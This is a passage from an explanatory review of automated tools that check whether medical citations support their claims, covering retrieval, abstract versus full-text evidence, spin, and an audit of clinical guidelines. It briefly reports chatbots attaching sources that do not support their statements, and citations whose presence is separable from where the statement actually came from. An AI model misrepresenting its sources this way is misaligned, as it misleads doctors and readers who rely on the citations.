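Sarol and colleagues then ran the stepwise method on 2,898 citations of the 100 most cited articles in PubMed Central's open-access collection. It flagged 34% of the citations, and at least one citation for 98 of the 100 articles. These results only weakly support their view that quotation errors are common in medicine. With a specificity of about 80%, the checker would flag about 20% of citations even if all of them were sound. At about 29 citations per article, false alarms alone would produce at least one flag for almost every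 article. The checker also misses about half of the real errors, so the true error rate could be above or below 34%.

### Rewriting the claim before the search

Both of these studies used the author's sentence unchanged as the search query and the text to judge. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding before verifying* that this makes searching and judging harder than necessary. They add a step called claim normalization, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rewrites the claim three times, each time from the previous version.

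The first rewrite narrows the sentence to the part that the reference should support, which by default is the clause just before the reference number. It also removes the citing author's own additions. For reference 2 in the hydralazine sentence, this leaves "hydralazine maintains blood flow to the placenta".

The second changes the perspective, so the claim becomes "The study found that hydralazine maintains blood flow to the placenta". He and colleagues had noticed that models sometimes failed to match an author and year in the claim to the paper they were given, and so marked faithful claims as errors.

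The third joins all the propositions that the reference should support into one sentence with "and", so that the search and the verdict cover all of them. The hydralazine claim has only one proposition left by this point. If a single reference had been cited for the whole sentence, the result would be "The study found that hydralazine lowers blood pressure in pregnancy and maintains blood flow to the placenta".

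GPT-5 mini then reads every sentence of the source and selects up to ten that are relevant to the rewritten claim. Because a language model may paraphrase the sentences it selects, software matches each one to the original text and discards any without a match (fewer than 0.1%). A classifier then labels the citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error.

The team tested 18 classifiers on 144 citations. Nine were relatively small models that they had trained on other citations from the same dataset. The other nine were language models from 2025 and 2026 without that training, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Average macro F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for the trained classifiers and from 0.47 to 0.56 for the language models. The gains of 12% and 10% that He and colleagues report are points on the F1 scale, and the relative gains are about twice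 as large. All 18 classifiers improved, with gains ranging from 2 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 18 points (Qwen 3.6 Plus).

The comparison slightly favours claim normalization, because He and colleagues compared each classifier's best result from seven set-ups with rewriting to its best from only three without. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because all 18 classifiers did best with the same evidence, the sentences that GPT-5 mini had picked using the rewritten claim.

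Most of the benefit came through retrieval. For the trained classifiers, the results by type of search were:

| How the evidence was chosen | Relevant sentences found | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 and reranker, original claim | 38% | 0.43 |
| BM25 and reranker, rewritten claim | 45% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini, original claim | 50% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 mini, rewritten claim | 64% | 0.55 |
| Human annotators | 100% | 0.55 |

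Finding 50% of the relevant sentences instead of 38% made almost no difference to the verdicts, while finding 64% worked as well as having all of them. He and colleagues suggest that evidence has to reach some threshold of quality before a classifier can use it, though they can't tell from their data where that threshold lies. It would also vary with the dataset. Their annotators marked about seven relevant sentences per claim, many of them redundant, so missing a third of them may do no harm. Sarol's students marked about one per claim, and missing the only relevant sentence does harm.

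The choice of classifier also affected performance, and price did not reliably predict which classifier did better. GPT-5 mini and the cheaper GPT-5 nano both reached a macro F1 of 0.69, while DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.36. The GPT-5 models may have had an advantage because a model from the same family had rewritten the claims and selected the evidence.

The process costs slightly more than one US cent per citation, or $110 to $122 for 10,000 citations. Nearly all of that pays for GPT-5 mini to read the full source. Checking an article with 85 quotations would cost about one dollar, which any journal could afford. Checking each of the 97.1 million references in Topaz and colleagues' audit once would cost more than $1 million.

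All the test citations come from library and information science, so the gains may not carry over to medicine, where one sentence often contains a dose, a patient group and an outcome. The first rewrite could also hide errors, because it removes the citing author's additions, including generalizations, and unjustified generalizations are a common quotation error. For example, authors who cited Porter and Jick's letter to support claims about outpatients were generalizing from hospital patients. If the rewrite treated the mention of outpatients as the author's addition, it would remove the error before the check began.

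### Models of 2026 on the medical corpus

Mocan and colleagues tested several 2026 models on 100 citations from Sarol's corpus. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the model RefVerifier now uses, was right in 72% to 73% of cases when given the passages the students had marked. It was right in 59% to 64% when given the three passages that RefVerifier's search ranked highest. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference. Smaller and open models did worse with the marked passages, at 59% to 65%, and even worse with the retrieved ones.

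Each of these figures has a margin of error of nearly ten points because the sample had only 100 citations. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the whole corpus, passing every citation would again have scored about 63%, no worse than GPT-5.6 Terra with retrieved passages. Mocan and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with published results on the corpus because they adapted its labels to their own verdicts.

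Retrieval from full papers was still difficult. GPT-5.6 Terra read the whole source and picked three passages. For 68% of citations, at least one of the three was a passage the students had marked. A conventional search with a strong reranker reached 69%. Some of the misses may be good passages that went unmarked, since the students often disagreed about which sentences were relevant.

The score also depends heavily on how one counts "partially supported", a verdict that the corpus does not have. The 72% figure counts it as support. When Mocan and colleagues counted it as "not enough information", accuracy fell to 32%. This 40-point drop means that for at least 40% of the citations, the students had chosen "accurate" and the model "partially supported". An editor who flagged every such verdict would get very frequent false alarms, while passing them all would let through errors like the one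 about hydralazine. In the test on eight manuscripts, where the tool matched one person's labels in 71% of cases, the most frequent disagreement was also between full and partial support. One reviewer who tried the tool would have changed about a third of its "partially supported" verdicts to "supported".

A search found no similar tests of the strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. How well they perform on support checks is therefore an open question, and older models' scores are not a safe guide.

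### A small model trained on synthetic claims

Running large models on millions of citations is expensive, and so is collecting human labels to train smaller ones. Jin and colleagues tried to solve both problems with Med-V1, the model they used to judge the references supplied by GPT-4o and GPT-5. It has three billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), a small fraction of what the largest models have, and they trained it on examples that other language models wrote and labelled.

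Jin and colleagues started from one million PubMed articles. For each one, they had GPT-4o mini write a claim that the article would support and another that it would refute. They instructed it not to write the second simply by inserting "not". A search engine then found the ten most relevant articles for each claim, and a panel of three language models voted on a verdict for each pairing. In one example, GPT-4o mini wrote that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss in liver transplantation more than epsilon-aminocaproic acid does. The search paired this claim with a different study, in which patients on epsilon-aminocaproic acid had lost the least blood, and the panel voted for a strong contradiction. The process produced 1.5 million examples, each with a claim, an article's title and abstract, a verdict and an explanation.

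The verdict is a score from −2 (strong contradiction) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strong agreement). The hydralazine claim probably belongs at +1, for partial agreement. But Jin and colleagues tested Med-V1 on five benchmarks that have only three labels, so they merged +1 with +2 and −1 with −2. The benchmark scores therefore don't show whether Med-V1 can tell a partly supported claim from a fully supported one.

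The benchmarks contain 14,274 pairs of claims and articles. The two versions of Med-V1, built on different small models, had average accuracies of 0.728 and 0.732. Much larger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored between 0.717 and 0.736. Before the extra training on synthetic examples, the two small models scored only 0.511 and 0.515.

The nearly identical scores of so many models may reflect the benchmarks more than the models. Two annotators reviewed 100 answers marked wrong from each version of Med-V1. In 68 cases for one version and 71 for the other, they judged that the model's answer was also acceptable or that the claim itself was faulty. For example, one claim listed four treatments as effective for post-traumatic stress disorder, but the source covered only two. Med-V1 answered "partial agreement" and the benchmark's label was "neutral", and either is defensible. In the most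 common type of real mistake, the model described the evidence correctly but gave a verdict that contradicted its description.

The annotators' review does not show that Med-V1's true accuracy is above 90%, because they checked only the answers that disagreed with the benchmark, and some of the answers that agreed may also have been wrong. The benchmarks are also easier than a medical paper in one respect, because most of their claims stand alone and the model doesn't have to work out which part of a sentence a reference covers. Med-V1 was also trained to judge titles and abstracts, not full papers.

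### Checking the sources in a chatbot's answer

A support check can also test language models' answers against the sources they cite, as SourceCheckup does. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its first version. GPT-4 wrote medical questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic's website, UpToDate and a Reddit forum. In January 2024, the team had five models answer the questions and list their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into single statements and compared every statement with every source.

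The splitting works in the opposite way to He and colleagues' third rewrite. GPT-4 split an answer giving the rate of an iron overload disease as "28.4% for men and 1.2% for women" into two statements, one for each sex. The checker can then report which half of a sentence lacks support. SourceCheckup counted a statement as supported if any source in the answer backed it. This avoids having to match references to claims, but it would be too lenient for a medical paper, where the hydralazine sentence would pass even if its two references were swapped.

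To validate GPT-4's verdicts, three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors on 81% to 88% of pairs, about as often as the doctors agreed with one another (85.2% on average). It agreed with the majority of the doctors on 88.0% of pairs. This higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4 is better than a doctor, because a majority verdict is steadier than any one person's and therefore easier to agree with.

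GPT-4 matched doctors here but scored 0.09 on inaccurate citations in Sarol's corpus, in tests from about the same time, probably because the kinds of error differed. Unsupported statements in a chatbot's answers are often absent from the source, and GPT-4 had to judge one simple statement at a time against the full text. In Sarol's corpus, it had to find a subtle distortion in a whole citing sentence, using five retrieved sentences that often did not include the relevant one. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to how well GPT-4 would check the references of a medical paper.

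SourceCheckup seems reliable for its intended purpose. Doctors reviewed 110 statements it flagged in answers from GPT-4 with web search, and confirmed that the sources given did not support 105 of them.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version, covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement or cited no usable source. These rates are for models that newer ones have since replaced.

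In the 2024 tests, the sources fully supported nearly 80% of the answers that GPT-4 with web search gave to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit, which were more open-ended. The model gave no source in more than 20% of its answers, although the instructions asked for one.

Web search largely eliminated invented links but did not ensure that the linked page supported the statement. With search, 99% of GPT-4's links led to a working page, compared with 69% without it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a possible reason why a cited page may not support the statement. Van Dort and Heuss examined the inner workings of a model that retrieves documents before it answers, and found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement had come from the cited passage.

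## What titles and abstracts leave out

Many checkers, including Med-V1, judge a citation from the source's title and abstract alone. The search engine described in *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) does the same. It answers medical questions from PubMed abstracts, then compares each claim in its answer with the abstract it cites. Abstracts are short. In Med-V1's training data, a title and abstract together averaged 271 words. Authors therefore have to leave out much of what other writers will later cite the paper for, and what they keep can make the results look better than they were.

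Porter and Jick's letter is an extreme case. Letters have no abstract, so an abstract-only checker would have only the title. Since the title doesn't mention hospitals, the checker would probably pass the later claims about outpatients.

### Why checkers stop at the abstract

One reason to check citations against abstracts is that they are easier to get than full papers. Anyone can download PubMed's abstracts in bulk, while many full papers are behind a paywall. In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) tried to fetch the 412 papers cited in a set of test claims and found abstracts for 94.9% of them and full texts for 80.8%. But about three in ten PubMed records have no abstract. Košprdić and colleagues collected roughly 36.8 million records up to February 2024, and about 25.5 million had one.

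Length also makes it harder to check citations against full papers. Many older language models accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and in VerifAI's collection a title and abstract together averaged 650. Newer models can take in a whole paper, but processing it makes up most of the cost of a support check.

The benchmarks also encourage checking claims against abstracts alone. SciFact, which several later test sets build on, pairs scientific claims with abstracts. Jin and colleagues write that full-text checking still lacks benchmarks with a label for each claim and a record of the passage behind it.

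A benchmark built on abstracts can penalise a checker for reading the full paper. If the evidence for a claim is only in the paper's results section, the benchmark's correct label is "not enough information", so a checker that finds the evidence and answers "supported" loses a point. High scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show how well a checker handles claims that need the full text.

### What is often only in the full text

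*SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) lists details that rarely appear in abstracts: experimental conditions, limits on the study population, details of statistical significance, and acknowledged limitations. Readers of a clinical trial usually also need the full text for subgroup results, most secondary outcomes, the exact definition of each outcome, and any changes to the protocol after the trial began. Guidelines often cite trials for these details, for example to support a dose for older patients.

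Harms are the best-documented omission. Bernal-Delgado and Fisher (2008), in *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm*, examined a random sample of 363 randomised trials published in leading medical journals in 2003. Harm appeared in the main text of 243 articles (66.9%) but in only 135 abstracts (37.2%), so at least 108 of the 243 articles (44%) reported harm in the text but not in the abstract. Across the earlier reviews collected in *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, the share of trials that met the standard for mentioning harms in the title or abstract ranged from 12% to 88%.

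Other evidence is in tables, figures and supplementary files, which a search through an article's sentences will miss. Sarol and colleagues left citations that rely on such evidence out of their corpus, although they describe them as "fairly common". Their scores on the corpus, and all later ones, therefore do not measure how well a system checks these citations.

The full text can be incomplete too. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, cites a review of 133 trial reports from 2006 and 2007. Of these, 89% mentioned adverse events, but 27% gave no information on severe ones and 48% gave none on patients who withdrew because of them. If a checker finds no evidence for a claim about harm, the evidence may exist but be unpublished.

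### Abstracts that disagree with their own papers

*A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) covers 17 studies of how often abstracts disagree with their full reports. The median rate of inconsistency was 39%, with a range of 4% to 78%. For major inconsistencies, such as a different primary outcome or main result, the median was 19%.

Neither median applies directly to citation checking. Eleven of the 17 studies compared conference abstracts with papers that came out later, sometimes years later. Researchers often present a study before it is finished, so its sample size and results can change for good reasons. All four studies behind the 19% figure were of this kind. A checker normally reads the abstract printed with the article, and only six studies compared that abstract with the article's own text:

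| Articles compared | What the raters counted | Abstracts affected |
|---|---|---|
| 264 in six general medical journals (1999) | Data that differed from the text or did not appear in it | 18% to 68%, depending on the journal |
| 400 in eight psychology journals (2002) | Information or claims that differed from the text or did not appear in it | 13% |
| 243 in six pharmacy journals (2004) | Similar faults, plus breaches of the journal's instructions and misplaced information | 61% |
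| 40 on spinal surgery (2014) | Similar faults, plus missing negative results | 75% |
| 126 on diagnostic accuracy (2013) | Only the best results, or stronger conclusions than in the text | 23% |
| 72 trials with a non-significant primary outcome (2010) | Conclusions that made the results look more favourable | 58% |

The raters counted such different things that an average of these rates would mean little. None of the articles is later than 2010, and abstracts may be better now. Still, even the lowest rate is about one abstract in eight.

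Some of these faults cause false alarms. If an author cites a trial for a negative result that its abstract omits, a checker that reads only abstracts will find no support for the claim. Other faults hide errors. If an author copies a wrong number from an abstract, the checker will find a match, and someone would have to read the full text to find the mistake.

### Abstracts that overstate results

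Researchers call it "spin" when authors report results in a way that misleads readers into viewing them more favourably. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, found 35 reports that had measured spin in trials, observational studies, studies of diagnostic tests and systematic reviews.

The 72 trials in the last row of the table come from a survey by Boutron and colleagues. In each trial, the treatment showed no statistically significant effect on the main outcome, but 58% of the abstracts had spin in their conclusions and 38% had it in their results. More recent surveys give similar or higher rates. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* reports spin in 35 of 66 allergy and immunology trials (53%), and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports it in 78.4% of 51 trials. *Spin in dental publications*, a scoping review, reports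 rates from 30% to 86% across the studies it covers.

Boutron's survey and the allergy and paediatric dentistry studies included only trials with non-significant results, whose authors have the strongest motive to stress something else, so they don't show that half of all medical abstracts mislead. The problem is different in systematic reviews. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* found spin in 28 of 54 abstracts on upper extremity surgery (51.9%), nearly always because the conclusion claimed a benefit despite reporting bias. That is a weakness in the evidence, and a writer who repeats the conclusion may still be quoting the review correctly.

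People can reasonably disagree about whether repeating a paper's overstated conclusion is a quotation error. "The authors concluded that the drug was effective" is accurate if they wrote that. But "The drug is effective" is a claim about the drug, and a trial with no significant difference on its main outcome doesn't support it. Medical writers mostly use the second form, so the checker should compare the claim with the trial's results.

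Authors often repeat the spin in the discussion, so reading the whole paper doesn't remove the problem. In *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses*, a small study of reviews of root canal treatment, one review had seven instances of spin in its abstract and five in its main text.

### Direct comparisons of abstracts and full text

Two studies each compared how well its classifiers matched human labels when given the abstract and when given sentences from the full text. In the table, the figures for Sarol and colleagues are for MultiVerS on medical citations. Those for He and colleagues are averages over their nine trained classifiers on non-medical citations.

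| Evidence given to the classifier | Macro F1, Sarol and colleagues | Macro F1, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract (with the title in Sarol's test) | 0.43 | 0.444 |
| Full text, best automated search | 0.52 | 0.551 |
| Full text, other automated searches | 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.425 to 0.439 |
| Sentences chosen by people | 0.75 | 0.550 |

In Sarol's test, the best search retrieved 20 sentences and raised macro F1 by nine points over the abstract alone, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they were right (59% against 56%). Most of the gain in macro F1 came from irrelevant citations, where F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.42. This makes sense, since a checker with only an abstract can't easily tell a paper that never mentions a subject from one that covers it in a later section. F1 rose only from 0.38 to 0.43 for inaccurate citations and stayed at 0.69 for accurate ones.

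He and colleagues' results are clearer. Full text beat the abstract by 11 points with the best search but did no better with the three weaker ones. Five of the nine classifiers did best with the abstract when they were given the author's original sentence and nothing was rewritten at any stage. All nine general-purpose language models in the study did best with some form of full text, so they may be better at using imperfect evidence.

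Sadeghi and colleagues gave four language models the abstract first, then added passages from the full text only if the model was undecided. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 79.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less than two points each, and GPT-4 fell from 82.2% to 81.3%. The test had only 91 citations, so one point is about one citation. The choice of passages again seemed to matter. In a version that used GPT-5.4 for abstracts and GPT-4 for passages, accuracy was 83.3% when a language model picked the passages and 86.7% when a similarity search did. The passages the language model picked more often led to a verdict of "supported" where the label was "not enough information", perhaps because they were about the right subject but didn't prove the claim.

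Full text helps only if the search finds the right passage. A checker advertised as offering "full-text analysis" may do no better than one that uses only abstracts, so a buyer should ask how often its search finds the evidence.

### Two opposite failures

In an invented example, a guideline states that severe bleeding affected 3% of patients over 75 on a certain blood thinner, and cites a trial. The trial's abstract covers only strokes, its main outcome. The bleeding figure is in a table of results by age, which lists 12 cases among 412 patients over 75. A checker that reads only the abstract finds nothing about bleeding and wrongly flags the citation.

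Searching the full text may not solve the problem. A search for bleeding rates by age will probably find the sentence "Bleeding rates by age appear in the table", which contains no numbers. If the software has extracted the table without its row and column headings, there is no way to tell what numbers such as 12 and 412 refer to, and a person needs to look at the original table.

In the second example, a review article states that a drug reduces chronic back pain. The trial it cites found that pain fell by 2.1 points on a ten-point scale with the drug and by 1.9 points with placebo. The difference of 0.2 points was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.8). But the abstract gives only the fall of 2.1 points and concludes that the drug "significantly reduced pain". Comparing patients with their own earlier scores instead of with the placebo group is one of the most common kinds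 of spin in the dental trials. The checker passes the citation because the review's sentence agrees with the abstract's.

The full text can supply what the abstract leaves out, but only if the checker uses it. Many systems stop once the abstract seems to support the claim. A system that continues to the full text may still retrieve a sentence from the discussion that repeats the conclusion, because that sentence resembles the claim more closely than the reported results do.

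### A rule for moving to the full text

Sadeghi and colleagues' system first checks a claim against the abstract and stops if the abstract supports or contradicts it. If the verdict is "not enough information", the system fetches the full text, retrieves the two most relevant passages and checks the claim against them.

The system settled 61 of the 91 test citations on the abstract alone, 57 of them correctly. Of the 30 that went on to the full text, it got 22 right, reaching a correct verdict on 13 and rightly leaving nine undecided. Of the other eight, it gave a wrong verdict on seven and left one undecided that the abstract should have settled.

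The 13 cases are weaker evidence for using full text than they seem. The labels came from the abstracts, so in those cases the abstract already contained the answer and GPT-5.4 had missed it. GPT-4, which made the second judgement, was also given the abstract, and part of the gain may come from using a different model. The contradicted claims were also artificial, because a language model had made them by negating real citing sentences.

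The first model should be cautious. On the other 565 citations in the set, GPT-5.4 labeled 33% of the supported claims undecided, an error that only leads to an unnecessary look at the full text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 34% of the undecided claims supported, and under this rule nobody would look at those again.

The rule deals with the first failure above, at least if the checker can read tables, but not with the second, because an overstated abstract produces a confident "supported". A safer version also sends some apparently settled citations to the full text:

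| Verdict on the abstract | Next step |
|---|---|
| Not enough information | Read the full text |
| Contradicted | Read the full text before flagging the citation |
| Supported, but the claim concerns a treatment effect, a harm, a subgroup or a secondary outcome, or a recommendation depends on it | Read the results and tables in the full text |
| Supported, and the claim is background whose details all appear in the abstract | Pass, and record that the check used only the abstract |

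For a treatment effect, the checker should look for the comparison between groups on the primary outcome and ignore the authors' conclusion. These additions to the rule are based on the two failures, not on a trial of the rule, and would require the full text for more than a third of citations. For a single manuscript, the cost of about a dollar hardly matters, and a journal could skip the abstract stage for any paper it can obtain. The rule is more useful in audits of thousands of papers, or when someone has to request each paper by hand.

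### Getting hold of the full text

Software usually tries free sources first. *CiteLLM* (2026) describes a tool that prioritizes open-access PDFs and converts them into structured text, keeping section titles and paragraphs. Sadeghi and colleagues' system tries the link in the reference, then preprint servers and open archives, and finally has a language model search the web. Of the 333 full texts it found, 253 came from PubMed Central and 80 from the web search. Half of the 412 attempts took under two seconds, but one in twenty took nearly a minute or longer.

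The checker also has to confirm that it has the right document. The same system accepts a file as full text if it contains at least 1,500 characters and does not begin like a correction or a retraction notice. But 1,500 characters is roughly 250 words, so a web page with only the abstract could pass. A minimum of several thousand characters, or a test for methods and results sections, would be safer. The system's test for abstracts found through database searches is also loose, because it requires only 30% of the main words in the cited title to match. The titles of two trials of different drugs for the same disease could easily share that many.

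If the paper is behind a paywall, the checker should record that it did not have access to the full text, and a person should try to get it through a library subscription or an interlibrary loan. Anyone who wants to upload a subscription copy to an outside language model should first check that the licence allows it. A journal can also ask the citing author for the passage that supports the claim. The author should have read the paper, so if they can't produce the passage, the editor has reason to doubt the citation.

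Software can't find any text in a scanned paper until optical character recognition converts the page images into text. This process can drop a decimal point or a minus sign, and either error could reverse a verdict, so a person should check any number that matters against the page image.

Papers in languages other than English often have an English abstract in PubMed, but the checker should still use the full text. A language model can translate it, and the checker should keep the original sentence beside the translation so that someone who knows the language can confirm the translation before the journal contacts the author.

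### Citations that remain undecided

Some citations will still be undecided. In Sadeghi and colleagues' test, the final verdict on 10 of the 91 was "not enough information". That verdict must not count as a pass, because the checker has found no support for the claim, but it doesn't prove an error either, because the evidence may be in a table or in a paper that nobody could obtain. These citations belong on a separate list for people to check, with the reason each one is undecided.

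Whether undecided citations count as unsupported can change a study's result. Jin and colleagues counted them as unsupported when they tested chatbots' references, but did not flag them in their audit of guidelines. In Sadeghi's test, an abstract-only checker that passed undecided citations would have passed 30 of the 91 citations without finding any evidence for them.

Leaving undecided cases out of a test also makes a checker look more accurate than it is. When Sadeghi and colleagues removed them, the models had only to choose between "supported" and "contradicted", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 93.2% of cases and GPT-4 in 91.9%. With the undecided cases included, their accuracy on the abstracts was 81.1% and 82.2%. A checker's report should therefore give the number of citations left undecided, the number passed on the basis of the full text, and the number passed on the abstract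 alone.

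## What an audit of 6,152 guideline articles found

Jin and colleagues used Med-V1, the small model they had trained on synthetic claims, to compare about 57,000 sentences from clinical guidelines with the titles and abstracts of the papers those sentences cited. The model flagged about 2,700 (5%) as contradicting their source. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged sentences and confirmed 32 as misattributions, the paper's term for sentences that their sources do not support. If that sample is typical, roughly 700 to 1,000 of the flagged sentences are misattributions. Nobody reviewed the other 54,000 or so sentences, so the number of errors among them is unknown.

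These results are from the fourth version of the paper. An earlier version had 28 confirmed misattributions.

### From guideline articles to single claims

In September 2025, the team collected every free full-text article published since 2015 that PubMed labels as a practice guideline. PubMed Central's text-mining versions of its articles mark where each citation appears, so software could extract the citing sentences. The team kept only sentences with a single reference. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove claims that could not be fact-checked, including sentences that only cite a method and those with unclear pronouns.

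Keeping only sentences with one reference avoids having to match each reference to part of a sentence. But the 57,000 sentences come to only about nine per article, and many guidelines cite a hundred papers or more. Sentences that sum up the evidence for a recommendation often cite several studies, so the audit excluded those that did. Its results may not apply to them, or to guidelines behind a paywall.

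### The model's verdicts

Med-V1 scored each pair of sentence and source on its five-point scale. In the table, the neutral share is 100% minus the other shares, and the pair counts are approximate.

| Verdict | Share | Pairs | Pairs reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement | 24.4% | 13,900 | 0 |
| Partial agreement | 29.8% | 17,000 | 0 |
| Neutral | about 41% | 23,400 | 0 |
| Partial contradiction | 3% | 1,600 | 50 |
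| Strong contradiction | 2% | 1,100 | 50 |

Med-V1 is instructed to answer "neutral" if the article doesn't address the claim, has too little information or is irrelevant. The neutral class therefore includes both sound citations whose evidence is only in the full text and references to entirely the wrong paper.

The instructions also require the model to answer "neutral" when the article describes different subjects, treatments or measurements from those in the claim, so even a model that followed them perfectly would miss a common and serious kind of quotation error. If a guideline cited Porter and Jick's letter to show that addiction is rare in outpatients, the correct answer would be "neutral", because the letter's patients were in hospital. The same applies to the rat experiment that researchers cited for a claim about lead in human blood.

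*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), a paper on general fact-checking, warns that evidence labelled insufficient can implicitly support or contradict a claim. It proposes having people sort such cases into five groups: truly insufficient, supported, contradicted, ambiguous, and invalid or unreadable. Doing this for a sample of Med-V1's neutral pairs would show how many are errors.

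Neutral verdicts should not all be counted as errors, because an abstract-only check probably fails to confirm many sound citations. If they were all counted as unsupported, as in Jin and colleagues' test of chatbots, about 46% of the guideline citations would be unsupported. That is close to the 45% to 53% Jin and colleagues found for GPT-5 when it gave full references from memory, and guideline panels are unlikely to cite that badly. If the check does fail to confirm many sound citations, the chatbots' rates are also too high.

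The 17,000 pairs with partial agreement probably contain errors too. This verdict means that the article offers indirect or tentative support, so a guideline that states a tentative finding as firm could easily receive it.

### How the annotators judged 100 flags

The team drew 50 pairs at random from the partial contradictions and 50 from the strong ones. Two annotators independently looked at the guideline's claim, then the abstract, then Med-V1's explanation. They discussed any disagreements and settled on one category for each pair:

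- a bad claim, if the sentence was too unclear to check
- not enough information, if the abstract lacked the necessary detail
- a model error, if the abstract supported the claim
- a validated misattribution, if the abstract clearly did not support the claim
- other explanations

The 68 flags that the annotators did not confirm may not all be false alarms. Some were model errors. Others came from bad claims produced by the extraction step, which a stricter filter could reduce. In other cases the abstract had too little information, and the full paper might support the guideline or contradict it. The 32% precision counts these unresolved cases as failures, so the true figure could be higher.

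It could also be lower, because the annotators confirmed the 32 misattributions from abstracts. A guideline author might have correctly quoted a number from a paper's results section even if the abstract gives a different one.

The earlier version of the paper, which reports 28 confirmed cases, describes a single reviewer. If both versions cover the same 100 flags, a second opinion changed the verdict on at least four of them. Two annotators are better than one, but both read the model's explanation before settling on a category, and a fluent explanation can persuade people that a weak flag is right. Reading the claim and the abstract first gave them some protection. A stronger design would have hidden the explanation and mixed in pairs that the model had passed, so that the annotators couldn't assume every pair had a problem.

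### Two of the confirmed errors

The earlier version describes two misattributions in detail. In the first, a guideline states that preventive enoxaparin, an anticlotting drug, reduced the risk of venous thromboembolism (clots in the veins) by 32% compared with placebo. The cited source reports clots in 2.5% of patients on enoxaparin and 4% on placebo. The relative reduction is (4 − 2.5) / 4, or 37.5%. Jin and colleagues treat this as a calculation error that misleads readers about the size of the effect.

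The guideline's number doesn't match the source, but this would probably count as a minor error in most studies of quotation errors, because the source does show a benefit and the guideline understates it. A doctor weighing the clots prevented against the risk of bleeding would find the absolute difference more useful. It is 1.5 percentage points, or one patient spared a clot for about every 67 treated. The 32% may also come from another outcome or analysis in the full paper, which the annotators did not consult. The 32 confirmed misattributions therefore can't be counted as 32 major quotation errors.

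The second example is more serious and harder to judge. A guideline says there is compelling evidence that childhood obesity is the most common risk factor for cardiovascular and metabolic diseases. According to Jin and colleagues, the cited paper found a weak negative association between childhood body mass index (BMI) and metabolic measures after adjustment for BMI. The adjustment was presumably for adult BMI, since a study can't adjust childhood BMI for itself.

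If so, the adjusted result is narrower than the guideline's claim. Obese children often become obese adults, and adjusting for adult BMI excludes the harm that arises this way. Childhood obesity could therefore predict later disease even though the adjusted association is weak or negative. The paper still doesn't show that obesity is the *most common* risk factor, so the citation is poor. But an expert might call the claim unsupported rather than contradicted, and a checker that reports only "contradiction" would hide that distinction.

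Jin and colleagues point out that a misattributed claim may still be true. If other studies support it, the panel only needs a better reference. In the enoxaparin example, the panel needs to correct a number. A panel would have to reconsider its recommendation only in some cases. The audit doesn't show how often this happens, because the annotators did not record whether a recommendation depended on the claim. Instead, they sorted the misattributions by topic and used the topic as a guide to the possible risk.

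Of the 32 errors, 17 were about the effectiveness of a treatment. Many of the errors involved percentages or statistical significance. Treatment claims may be more common in guidelines than other claims, and they often contain numbers, which makes a contradiction easier to spot in an abstract. The count therefore doesn't show that guideline authors misquote treatment effects more often than other findings. To compare error rates between topics, the team would also have had to sort a sample of all 57,000 pairs by topic.

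### Estimating the real errors among the flags

The simplest estimate multiplies 2,700 flags by 32%, which gives about 860 misattributions. But the sample had equal numbers of partial and strong contradictions, while the full set has more partial ones. Each confirmed case in the partial sample therefore represents 1,600 / 50 = 32 pairs, and each one in the strong sample represents 1,100 / 50 = 22. If *a* of the 32 confirmed cases were partial contradictions, the estimate is

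32*a* + 22(32 − *a*) = 704 + 10*a*

| Confirmed among 50 partial contradictions | Confirmed among 50 strong contradictions | Estimated misattributions among all flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 704 |
| 10 | 22 | 804 |
| 16 | 16 | 864 |
| 22 | 10 | 924 |
| 32 | 0 | 1,024 |

The first and last rows are the limits. Strong contradictions should be more reliable flags than partial ones, which would put the estimate somewhat below 860, but the distinction between partial and strong is uncertain. Three annotators with biomedical training scored a sample of Med-V1's training data on the same five-point scale, and each annotator working alone matched the group's final score in only 54% to 69% of cases.

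Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With 32 of 100 flags confirmed, the 95% confidence interval for the precision is about 24% to 42%. Even if partial and strong flags were equally precise, the number of real errors could range from about 640 to 1,130. The four extra cases in the newer version raise the simple estimate by about 110.

The estimated 860 misattributions are 1.5% of the pairs, or about one for every seven guideline articles. This rate includes only detected contradictions, so quoting it as the rate at which guidelines misquote their sources would be a mistake.

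### How much the audit may have missed

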